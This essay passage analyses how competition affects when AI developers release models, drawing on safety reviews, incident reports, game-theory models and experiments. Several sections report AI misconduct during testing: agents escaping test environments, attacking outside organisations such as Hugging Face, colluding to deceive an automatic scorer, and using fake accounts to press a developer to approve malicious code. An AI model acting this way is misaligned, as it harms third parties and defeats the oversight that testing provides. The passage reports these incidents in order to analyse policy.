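METR's review of this argument is the most direct outside judgement of a leading company's tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)'s best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher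 risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In other words, the models were probably safe enough to use, but the tests were not the main reason for thinking so. If new models are more capable, that reassurance weakens, and a firm will have to rely more on tests of unknown precision. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact it but made no redactions.

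Tests of dangerous abilities have a related problem with thresholds. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that can fail to reveal how dangerous a system is but never exaggerate it. This matches the release game's assumption that safe systems always pass. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, with sensitivity r, they detect that a system has crossed a threshold with probability:

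1 − e^(−rd)

Here d is how far the system is past the threshold. With r = 2, the probability is 39% when d is 0.25, 63% when it is 0.5 and 86% when it is 1. The tests therefore work well on systems far past the threshold and poorly on those that have only just crossed it, which is when a warning would be most useful. A single value of β does not capture this difference. Bova and colleagues add that competition can make the problem worse, because laboratories in a hurry may not build good tests or may not act on the results.

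For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is more pessimistic about the whole field. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on a published alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to pass such tests.

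The release game also assumes that a failed test proves a system unsafe. Real tests raise false alarms, and AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce them. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat, so if any cheating counted as a failure, no firm would have a system to release. Firms must therefore decide how much bad behaviour to allow, and a firm that fears losing customers to a rival can allow more instead of waiting. A stricter limit catches more unsafe systems but also rejects more safe ones, so the firm partly chooses β.

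This evidence doesn't give a single value for β, because tests can be very precise for common, easily seen faults and nearly useless for faults that are rare or appear only when a system isn't under test. In the two-firm example with a risk of 54%, waiting was the better joint plan only if each test caught more than about 92% of unsafe systems. Nothing in METR's review suggests that tests for misalignment catch that many.

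### Is testing harmless?

The release game assumes that a system can't do damage while its developer tests it. If it can, waiting has a downside that the game leaves out. In 2026, AI agents under test attacked real organisations several times.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests from an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

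Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of these cases. In August it found the fourth in a set of records that the first search had missed. That case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In the release game, everyone knows by the end of the period whether a system has done harm. But Anthropic took about seven months to learn of an incident in its own tests, and a firm can't withdraw a system in response to harm it hasn't noticed.

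In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The attack became public on July 16, when Hugging Face reported it, and on July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

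A third group of incidents happened at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

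A test can be more dangerous than a release in some respects. Testers often switch off safeguards that ordinary customers would face so they can measure what a model can do, as they did in the Anthropic and AISI cases. A model that helps build its successor also has access that few customers have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers the company's internal use a more likely source of catastrophic harm than outside use, at least for kinds of misalignment that are already known or that appear only in certain contexts. Delaying general release doesn't prevent such harm if the company uses the model internally in the meantime, but it still helps prevent misuse by outsiders.

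Tests that themselves cause harm can push a firm towards early release. With L = δ = 1, a risk of 60% and a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, the firm with no rival earned 0.28 by testing first and 0.20 by releasing early. If testing an unsafe system costs the firm a fraction h of its full liability, testing first earns 0.28 − 0.6h, which is less than 0.20 once h exceeds about 13%. At h = 20%, the firm releases early. If consumers gain as much as the firm does (C = 1) and a disaster causes society a loss of 4, society loses 0.8 on average. It would have lost 0.16 if the firm had tested first, and nothing if the firm had dropped the system.

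The incidents of 2026 did nowhere near 13% of the damage of a catastrophe, so for now they hardly weaken the case for testing. The damage could rise with more capable systems, and it depends on how well testers contain them. In one AISI test, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach AISI's own systems from a service on the open internet. AISI credits secure design with preventing a breach, and it has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

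When an accident during a test becomes public, it also gives rivals with similar systems some of the information that, in the game, they could get only from a release.

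## Do competing developers release before testing is done?

OpenAI has reportedly cut its safety testing from months to days, and Anthropic has dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Both changes look like responses to competition, but in the release game, a firm with no rival also releases early if it expects to profit in the first period. Showing that competition is the reason would require evidence that the same firm would have waited if it had no rival. Companies' actions and their explanations for them provide a little of this evidence. Experiments provide some more, because the experimenter sets every payoff.

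### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). Testers reportedly had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). When a journalist asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

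A test's precision depends on the number of trials, so a shorter test can be as precise as a longer one. An automated system that runs 30,000 trials in a week has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, while a team that runs 1,000 by hand over six months would probably miss it. Automation helps much less with tests that need people or laboratories. Some OpenAI researchers told the Financial Times that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping with biological weapons, and tests of that kind are hard to speed up. Anthropic (2026) supported a laboratory trial on biological risks and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

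The eight people knew how much time they had, but they may not have known why. The press reports give competition from Google, Meta and xAI as the reason, which is plausible. But even a company with no rivals might spend less time testing each model if it released models more often and each differed less from the one before.

### Two "code reds"

OpenAI's response to Google's Gemini 3 is better evidence of motive, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the competition. On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released the model, he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reports that he also promised that a new reasoning model, which had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations, would come the following week. Qi treats the episode as the predictable outcome of a race with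 a strong first-mover advantage.

The memo shows that a rival's release made OpenAI hurry, but the press accounts don't mention any cut in testing. The new model was probably close to finished if OpenAI could already compare it with Gemini 3. Altman also told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). These agents can do kinds of damage that a chatbot can't, so competition over ChatGPT may have delayed a riskier product.

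Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, and its history comes closer to showing how one firm behaves with and without a rival on the market. In 2022 Google had an unreleased chatbot. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time" and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, on November 30, 2022. Google later released products with conspicuous faults. Its first Gemini model drew complaints about inaccurate images and text, and the AI summaries in its search engine told users to eat glue. By November 2025, Google was putting Gemini 3 into many of its products on the day of the model's release.

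This is consistent with Google waiting while it led and hurrying once it had fallen behind, but there are other explanations. Google's technology improved over those three years, so it had less reason to hold back in 2025. Pichai was also speaking with hindsight, and he had a reason to describe Google as careful rather than slow. The faults that Google let through were mostly embarrassing, so we can't infer much from them about how much risk of a catastrophe it would accept to catch up.

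### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the firm that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

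When Anthropic announced the change, it also gave reasons other than competition. It said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. For example, a RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A company with no competitors would have had some of these problems too.

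Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe depends on how harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a careful firm's system has a 5% risk of being unsafe and its rival's has a 10% risk. If harm is proportional to the number of users and the firms split the market evenly, the expected harm is 7.5% of D, the harm an unsafe system would do if it served everyone. If the careful firm pauses, the rival serves everyone and the expected harm rises to 10% of D. But if a handful of users is enough to cause the full harm, a pause by the careful firm lowers the expected total from 15% of D to 10%. The policy is about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, where a few users may well be enough. For those risks, the argument depends mainly on what the careful firm would later do with the influence and research it had kept by not pausing.

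The company has replaced its promise with conditional ones. The first two in this table concern only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
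| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections match theirs |
| One competitor has a better protection, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A firm that feared a FOMO-driven race would make the promise in the second row, which is to hold back as long as the others do. But Anthropic's promise applies only if the company has "strong evidence" about all of its competitors. In the two-firm example with k = 0.7, a firm does better by waiting only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will wait. That level of confidence is hard to reach with more rivals. If each of five competitors has an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is 59%.

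Rivals also need to believe the promises will last. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026. A company may have good reasons to revise its rules that often, but a competitor deciding whether to hold back a model for six months can't be sure which version will apply when that time is up.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, it gave a small group of partners access to the model through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it made this decision because of the large increase in capabilities, and that it would use its findings to inform the release and safeguards of later models.

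Guerreiro and colleagues cite the project as an example of beta testing, but it fits only partly. In the release game, a firm tests because it doesn't know whether its system is dangerous. Anthropic had already concluded that this one was too dangerous to release without new safeguards. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes the purpose as giving the software industry time to prepare. The partners used the model to search their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did learn from this, for instance that people could not check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. But the main benefit of the delay was the repairs, which would have been worth making even if Anthropic had learned nothing about its model.

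The restriction lasted nine weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to about 50 partners |
| June 2 | It announces about 150 more |
| June 9 | It releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public |
| June 12 | The US government orders it to cut off foreign users, and it disables the model for everyone |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
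| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the new restricted version, but had extra safeguards. It passed risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some harmless requests would go to the weaker model too.

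On June 2, a week before the release, Anthropic had written that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Ten days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that government bodies, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Some version of the safeguards must therefore have been in testing by June 2. Anthropic may have fixed the last problems in the week before release, or it may have decided that imperfect safeguards were enough. It said in the later statement that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer at present.

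Fear of an imminent rival does not explain the release date well. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so by its own estimate it had until about December before they caught up. A firm with a long lead could still hurry, because every month alone on the market brings in customers whom a rival must later win over. But a firm with no rival would also want to start selling as soon as it thought the product was safe enough, especially if the product cost twice as much as its previous best.

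OpenAI responded by criticizing the announcement and adopting a similar policy. According to Axios, it gave unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by July the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. These restrictions are consistent with a firm that wants to wait as long as its rival waits, but also with one that fears the same misuse for its own reasons. The government's request is little evidence of what OpenAI would have chosen freely.

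### Taking a release back

The suspension of Fable 5 was a rare test of whether a company can undo a large release. Anthropic received the government's order on June 12, three days after launch. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to identify them, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It therefore disabled the model, which it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A company can thus technically withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Choi and colleagues assume.

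The decision to withdraw was much more complicated than in their model, where everyone learns within one period whether a released system is safe. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without one. It argued that recalling models on such evidence would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The government lifted the order after eighteen days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

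In the release game, a firm that withdraws an unsafe system loses nothing beyond its liability, because the system has no further value. If the system might be safe, withdrawing it means losing customers over what could be a false alarm. A firm in a close race has more to lose from a false alarm, so it may wait for stronger evidence. Competition could then make releases harder to reverse, even if it did not make them earlier.

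Withdrawal may also come too late to prevent all the harm. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a method that defeated most of Fable's safeguards, and it relied on monitoring to detect and stop attacks quickly. But an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline. Suppose that a fraction u of the second period's harm continues after withdrawal. A firm with no rival and no test then profits from early release up to a risk of:

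(1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L(1 + uδ))

With δ = 1 and L = 100, this limit is about 2.0% if the harm stops completely, 1.3% if half of it continues and 1.0% if all of it does.

OpenAI has also withdrawn models voluntarily. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much, a fault it had not specifically tested for before release. In 2026, it paused limited internal use of a new model after failures that its tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures and restored access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The internal pause was much less disruptive than a public withdrawal would have been, since no customers depended on the model.

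### Slowing down without a promise from rivals

OpenAI went further in August 2026 and slowed down its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models OpenAI planned to deploy next. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI said it slowed down mainly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in the company's framework.

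OpenAI paused without an assurance from its competitors, so being first was not all that mattered. Six months earlier, Anthropic had argued that a firm that paused alone might make the world less safe. The release game can explain OpenAI's behaviour without assuming that its goals changed. An accident raises a firm's estimate of its own risk, and therefore the loss it expects from going ahead. The attack may also have raised OpenAI's expected liability, since regulators and victims would be less forgiving a second time.

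The pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a lead. It lasted two weeks, which is about 8% of the time between models if a firm releases one every six months, and by December Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra alongside rivals' models. The larger sacrifice may have been the training run that OpenAI kept on hold, but outsiders can't tell how much that delayed its products. They also can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused if a rival had been about to release something better.

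### People in an artificial race

An experiment can remove some of this uncertainty by fixing what each player stands to gain. Domingos and Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment's design and compares its 341 human participants with language models.

Two players race over several rounds. In each round, each player secretly chooses safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5. A safe player earns 1 point if the other is also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe player earns 2.4 points against a safe player and 2 against another unsafe one. After the fifth round and every later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending. When it ends, the player who is ahead wins 100 points, or the two split the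 prize if they are tied.

The winner may still lose everything. The probability of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser always keeps the points from the rounds.

Even at the highest maximum risk, a player can gain from a little recklessness. If a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and both players are always safe, each earns 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them instead chooses unsafe development just once, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected score is about 99. The danger is that the other player responds.

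In a simulation where successful strategies spread through a population, players chose unsafe development 99% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 98% when it was 60%, and only 2% when it was 90%. Human participants, by contrast, chose unsafe development 56% of the time over the first five rounds, and Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the versions with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Participants were more likely to choose it after the other player had done so, and when they were behind.

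Players who were behind took more risks, and this is the result most relevant to motive. A player falls behind by choosing unsafe development less often than the other player, so cautious people should be behind more often, and we would expect them to stay cautious. The extra risk-taking therefore suggests that being behind changed players' behaviour. However, Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned comparison, and did not assign players at random to be ahead or behind.

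The experiment supports the idea that people hurry because they fear being left behind, which resembles Google's change after ChatGPT. It is less informative about a catastrophe, because participants risked only their own winnings. They also couldn't test first, or wait and learn from the other player's accident. The prize and the relation between the two players' risks were the same in every version, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a larger first-mover advantage or a higher ρ.

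### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, with these results for the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

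Most of the models were more uniform than people. About 39% of the human participants started cautiously, while half started aggressively and then tended to match what the other player did. GPT-5-nano fell into the cautious group 99% of the time, and the Gemini models almost never did.

Part of this contrast may arise because the models played against copies of themselves. With both Claude models, the two copies nearly always played safe in the first round, so they seldom had to respond to an aggressive opening. If a model tends to imitate its opponent, a small difference in how it starts can grow into a large difference over the whole race. Matches between different models would show how a cautious model reacts to a reckless one, which is closer to the situation of rival firms.

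Small changes in the instructions also altered the models' behaviour. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved much like people who had fallen behind, choosing unsafe development more often when it was last (33% of rounds) than when it was leading (20%). When the instructions gave it one of the two most risk-tolerant personalities, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding players had no consistent effect on how much risk the models took.

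The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story around the game changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did. If a player reacts to the letters instead of weighing a prize against a risk, we can learn little from its choices about why firms race. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but the test of the rules did not include them.

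### When the race is a story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 written descriptions of dangerous situations, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. In 39% of cases, the models did not choose the action that was best for the two sides together.

The results are more informative when separated by type of game. In a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the release game when a race is certain. In a *Stag Hunt*, each side prefers restraint if the other shows it too, as in a FOMO-driven race. These are some of the models' rates of restraint or cooperation:

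| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

A player who cared only about its own payoff and trusted the other side would score 0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100% in the Stag Hunt. Choi and colleagues assume such players in much of their analysis, where firms settle on the better of two equilibria. In the table, only Gemini 3 Flash comes close to this pattern. Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 usually raced even when mutual restraint would have been better for them, as a selfish player does if it expects its rival to race. If real firms were like these two models, FOMO-driven races would be common, and an analysis that assumes firms settle on the better equilibrium would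 miss much of the problem.

GPT-5.2's choices are harder to explain, because it cooperated more often when betrayal would raise its payoff than when it wouldn't. No consistent level of selfishness and trust would produce that pattern. It may have responded more to the stories, which GPT-5.1 wrote, than to the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues found that how the games were presented affected the models' choices.

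Changing the rules of the game improved outcomes by up to 31%, and adding a mediator worked best. The models are older than today's best, and a company's managers may make decisions differently. The results would apply more directly to release dates if companies began to rely on such models to help set them.

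## Which policies would bring release dates closer to the social optimum?

If an unsafe system would do enormous harm, two firms should usually both wait and test. Choi and colleagues prove this for their two-firm game, as long as later payoffs don't weigh much more than present ones. They need that condition because testing misses some unsafe systems, which then do their harm in the second period instead of the first.

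### How much harm does waiting prevent?

If 100 pairs of perfectly correlated systems each carry a 60% risk of being unsafe, about 60 pairs will be unsafe. If both firms release early, all 60 cause a disaster. If both firms wait and each acts on its own private test, which catches 75% of unsafe systems, about 26 pairs still cause a disaster. Waiting therefore prevents about 34 disasters and delays the other 26.

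When the two periods count equally (δ = 1), waiting does less harm. At δ = 3, the 26 late disasters count as 79, which is more than the 60 early ones. For perfectly correlated systems, waiting does more harm once δ exceeds 1/(1 − β²), or about 2.3 in this example.

As in the one-firm case, this exception arises only because the model multiplies the cost of a late disaster by δ. Without that multiplier, waiting does less harm than early release at any δ.

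Choi and colleagues compare waiting only with early release. A third option is never to release the systems at all, and if the harm is large enough, that is the best of the three. The table shows which option is best for society at different levels of social harm, D, when the systems are perfectly correlated, δ is 1 and consumers gain as much as the firms do (C = 1):

| Prior risk and test precision | Release early | Wait and test | Never release |
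|---|---|---|---|
| 60% risk, 75% test | D below 2.4 | D from 2.4 to 3.0 | D above 3.0 |
| 54% risk, 92.5% test | D below 2.0 | D from 2.0 to 11.8 | D above 11.8 |
| 1% risk, 92.5% test | D below 231 | D from 231 to 1,371 | D above 1,371 |

With a poor test, waiting is the right choice only within a very narrow range of harm levels. Better tests widen this range considerably. In the last row, a 99% test would raise the upper limit from 1,371 to about 9,950. A policy that makes firms wait is therefore worth much more if it also improves the tests.

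Choi and colleagues also find that two early releases are always at least as good for society as one. If an early release is worthwhile as an experiment, a second reveals more, and in their model it adds no harm because the two firms split the market. But if a few users could cause the harm, the second release would add its own damage. If the systems were also nearly identical, one early release would reveal almost as much as two, so a regulator that wanted an experiment should allow only one.

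### What liability can't fix

For the same reason, the liability that is right for one firm, D/(1 + C), also makes two firms' joint profit rise and fall with social welfare. But a firm deciding alone doesn't maximise joint profit.

In the earlier example of a certain race, the risk was 55%, the systems were perfectly correlated, the test was perfect, k was 0.8 and L was 1. If C is 1 and D is 2, that liability is exactly right:

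| | Joint profit | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Both release early | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Waiting would be better for both the firms and society, but the firms still race to release. They do so because each firm pays the right amount for the harm it does to outsiders but doesn't pay for the customers it takes from its rival.

A court could stop this race by imposing excessive liability. Above about 1.06, the race is no longer certain, and above 1.31, waiting is the dominant strategy. The extra liability does no damage when tests are perfect, because firms that wait never release an unsafe system. But if tests are imperfect, it makes firms drop some systems that society would want.

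Competition may still be a smaller problem than inadequate liability. In this example, competition multiplies the odds of disaster that firms accept by 1.3, or by 1.6 if each expects the other to rush. With a quarter of the correct liability, even a firm with no rival accepts 4 times the socially optimal odds, and two rivals accept 5.2 to 6.4 times those odds. Competition matters more when the future is longer, but a government that could fix only one of the two problems should probably start with liability.

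It is hard to make a company pay in full for the largest harms, because it can't pay more than it has. Insurance could in principle cover the rest, but Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

### Would open models and public computing weaken the race?

Once liability is set correctly, Choi and colleagues recommend addressing the causes of the race, which are the first-mover advantage and the similarity of the systems. They suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models lower k by giving customers a cheaper alternative and making them less dependent on one supplier. They also favour giving academic researchers more computing power and data, for instance through the National AI Research Resource in the United States. This could lower ρ by making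 designs more varied.

k would have to fall a lot. In the example above, waiting becomes dominant only when k drops from 0.8 to about 0.61. If there are no new customers, the share of the early firm's customers who reconsider when a rival arrives would have to rise from 40% to 78%.

Open weights may also make systems more alike, because many developers can build on the same model. Suppose that k falls from 0.8 to 0.75, but ρ rises from 0.4 to 1. The gain from being first, Ep, then rises from 0.090 to 0.113. This puts it above the expected first-period loss of 0.10, so a race that was only possible becomes certain. The objection is much weaker at low levels of risk, because ρ then has very little effect on Ep.

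A more serious objection is that the case for these policies assumes every release is reversible, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. With a risk of 54%, C = 1 and D = 4, early release leaves society worse off by 0.32 if the firms can withdraw their systems and by 2.48 if they can't. A government could avoid much of this danger by supporting the open release only of models already in closed use for some time, though an older model would be a weaker competitor. Rules that let customers take their data and settings to another supplier would also lower k, without any irreversible release.

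Qi adds that an open model can speed up the race even before its release, because a leader that expects a free alternative soon has a reason to sell its own model first. Qi thinks this fits the history of Meta, which published its Llama models while trailing OpenAI and Google. Qi concludes that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous.

More varied technology also has a drawback, because firms learn less from each other. Suppose one firm releases early while the other waits, each system has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and testing catches 75% of unsafe systems. The second firm never releases an unsafe system if the two systems are perfectly correlated, but does so 15% of the time if they are independent.

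But this loss occurs only if a firm releases early. If both firms wait, neither can learn from the other's release, and variety is an advantage. With a risk of 54%, a 92.5% test, C = 1 and D = 4, society gains 0.61 when both firms wait with identical systems and 1.14 when they wait with independent ones, mainly because it is more likely that at least one independent system is safe.

Public computing has fewer risks than open weights if academics use it for research. It could also improve the tests, since researchers with enough computing power could check companies' claims. But if it mainly helps new companies enter the market, it may add competitors to the race.

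### Why do taxes fail when beliefs are private?

Even correct liability works only if the developer takes the risk seriously. Suppose a disaster would cost 100, C is zero, and the developer must pay for all the harm. Society puts the risk at 5%, so it expects a release to lose about 4 over one period. A developer that puts the risk at 0.5% expects to gain about 0.5 after paying for the harm, so it releases at once.

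A government could instead tax the developer before release, based on society's estimate of the risk. A tax of 5 would deter this developer. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax can produce the best outcome, but only if the government knows what each developer believes.

The difficulty is the size of the beta test. In the earlier example, there were a million potential users, and 100,000 testers would guarantee an answer. Suppose that a tax brings the developer's cost per tester to 40:

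| Developer's view of the risk | Value of an answer, per user | Testers at a cost of 40 | Testers at a cost of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as society's | 1 | 1,560 | 390 |
| More optimistic | 2 | 6,250 | 1,560 |

The optimistic developer values test results more than the worried one does, because it expects them to permit a release. The socially optimal test has about 1,560 people, and no single tax would lead both developers to choose that size. The government could ask each developer what it believes and set its tax to match, but the right tax is higher for optimists, so an optimist would pretend to be worried to get the lower tax.

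Taxes do work once the test results are public. The government can then leave a system untaxed if it looks beneficial and take all its revenue if it looks harmful, which leads every developer to the right decision.

### How required testing and approval work

The best policy in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues has two steps. First, the regulator either allows full release or limits the developer to a beta test of a given size. Then it looks at the results and either approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

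The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In the example it allows at most 1,560 testers, and both developers use the full allowance because neither would choose a smaller test. Approval also works when developers can't pay for large harms, because it doesn't rely on a later payment. Financial regulators already use something similar, called *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms try products on a limited number of customers. Britain introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them.

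The argument relies on two assumptions that favour the regulator. The first is that every developer is at least as optimistic as society, so a maximum test size is enough. A developer more worried than society might run too small a test, and a maximum would not make it run a larger one. The second is that the regulator shares society's beliefs, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to measure welfare. A real regulator that overestimated the danger would impose its mistake on everyone.

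Their model has only one developer. With two rivals, approval has a further advantage because neither firm can release early, so neither has to fear that the other will. This works at any k and also ends the FOMO-driven race.

A regulator that sees both firms' results can also use one system's failure to stop the other. Take perfectly correlated systems with a risk of 54%, 75% tests, C = 1 and D = 4:

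| What happens | Social welfare |
|---|---|
| Both firms release early | −0.32 |
| Both test, and each acts on its own result | −0.03 |
| The regulator stops both if either fails, and the tests miss the same faults | 0.38 |
| The regulator stops both if either fails, and the tests err independently | 0.79 |

In the last row, two mediocre tests do more good than two 92.5% tests whose results stay private (0.61). However, the regulator must have some idea of ρ, because if the systems are unrelated, stopping both after one failure would block many safe ones. It must also check how the firms test, because a firm that wants approval has a reason to choose an easy test. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the results are public and nobody can distort them.

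### A standard or a waiting period?

A regulator could set a standard that systems must meet, or it could just make firms wait. Qi compares these policies in the model where firms can release at any moment. In Qi's main example, the leader keeps 70% of the market:

| Policy | First release | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Credible promises to wait | 2.40 | 0.70 |
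| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 | 0.38 | −1.14 |

The tax falls short, as liability does in the two-firm game, because each firm pays for the harm but still wants to release first. A standard works because a firm can't be first by releasing a system that doesn't meet it.

Qi overstates the damage from having no rule by assuming that both firms release at 0.38. If the second firm waited until 2.40 instead, welfare would be about 0.06. A standard would still improve on that, but by about half as much as the table shows.

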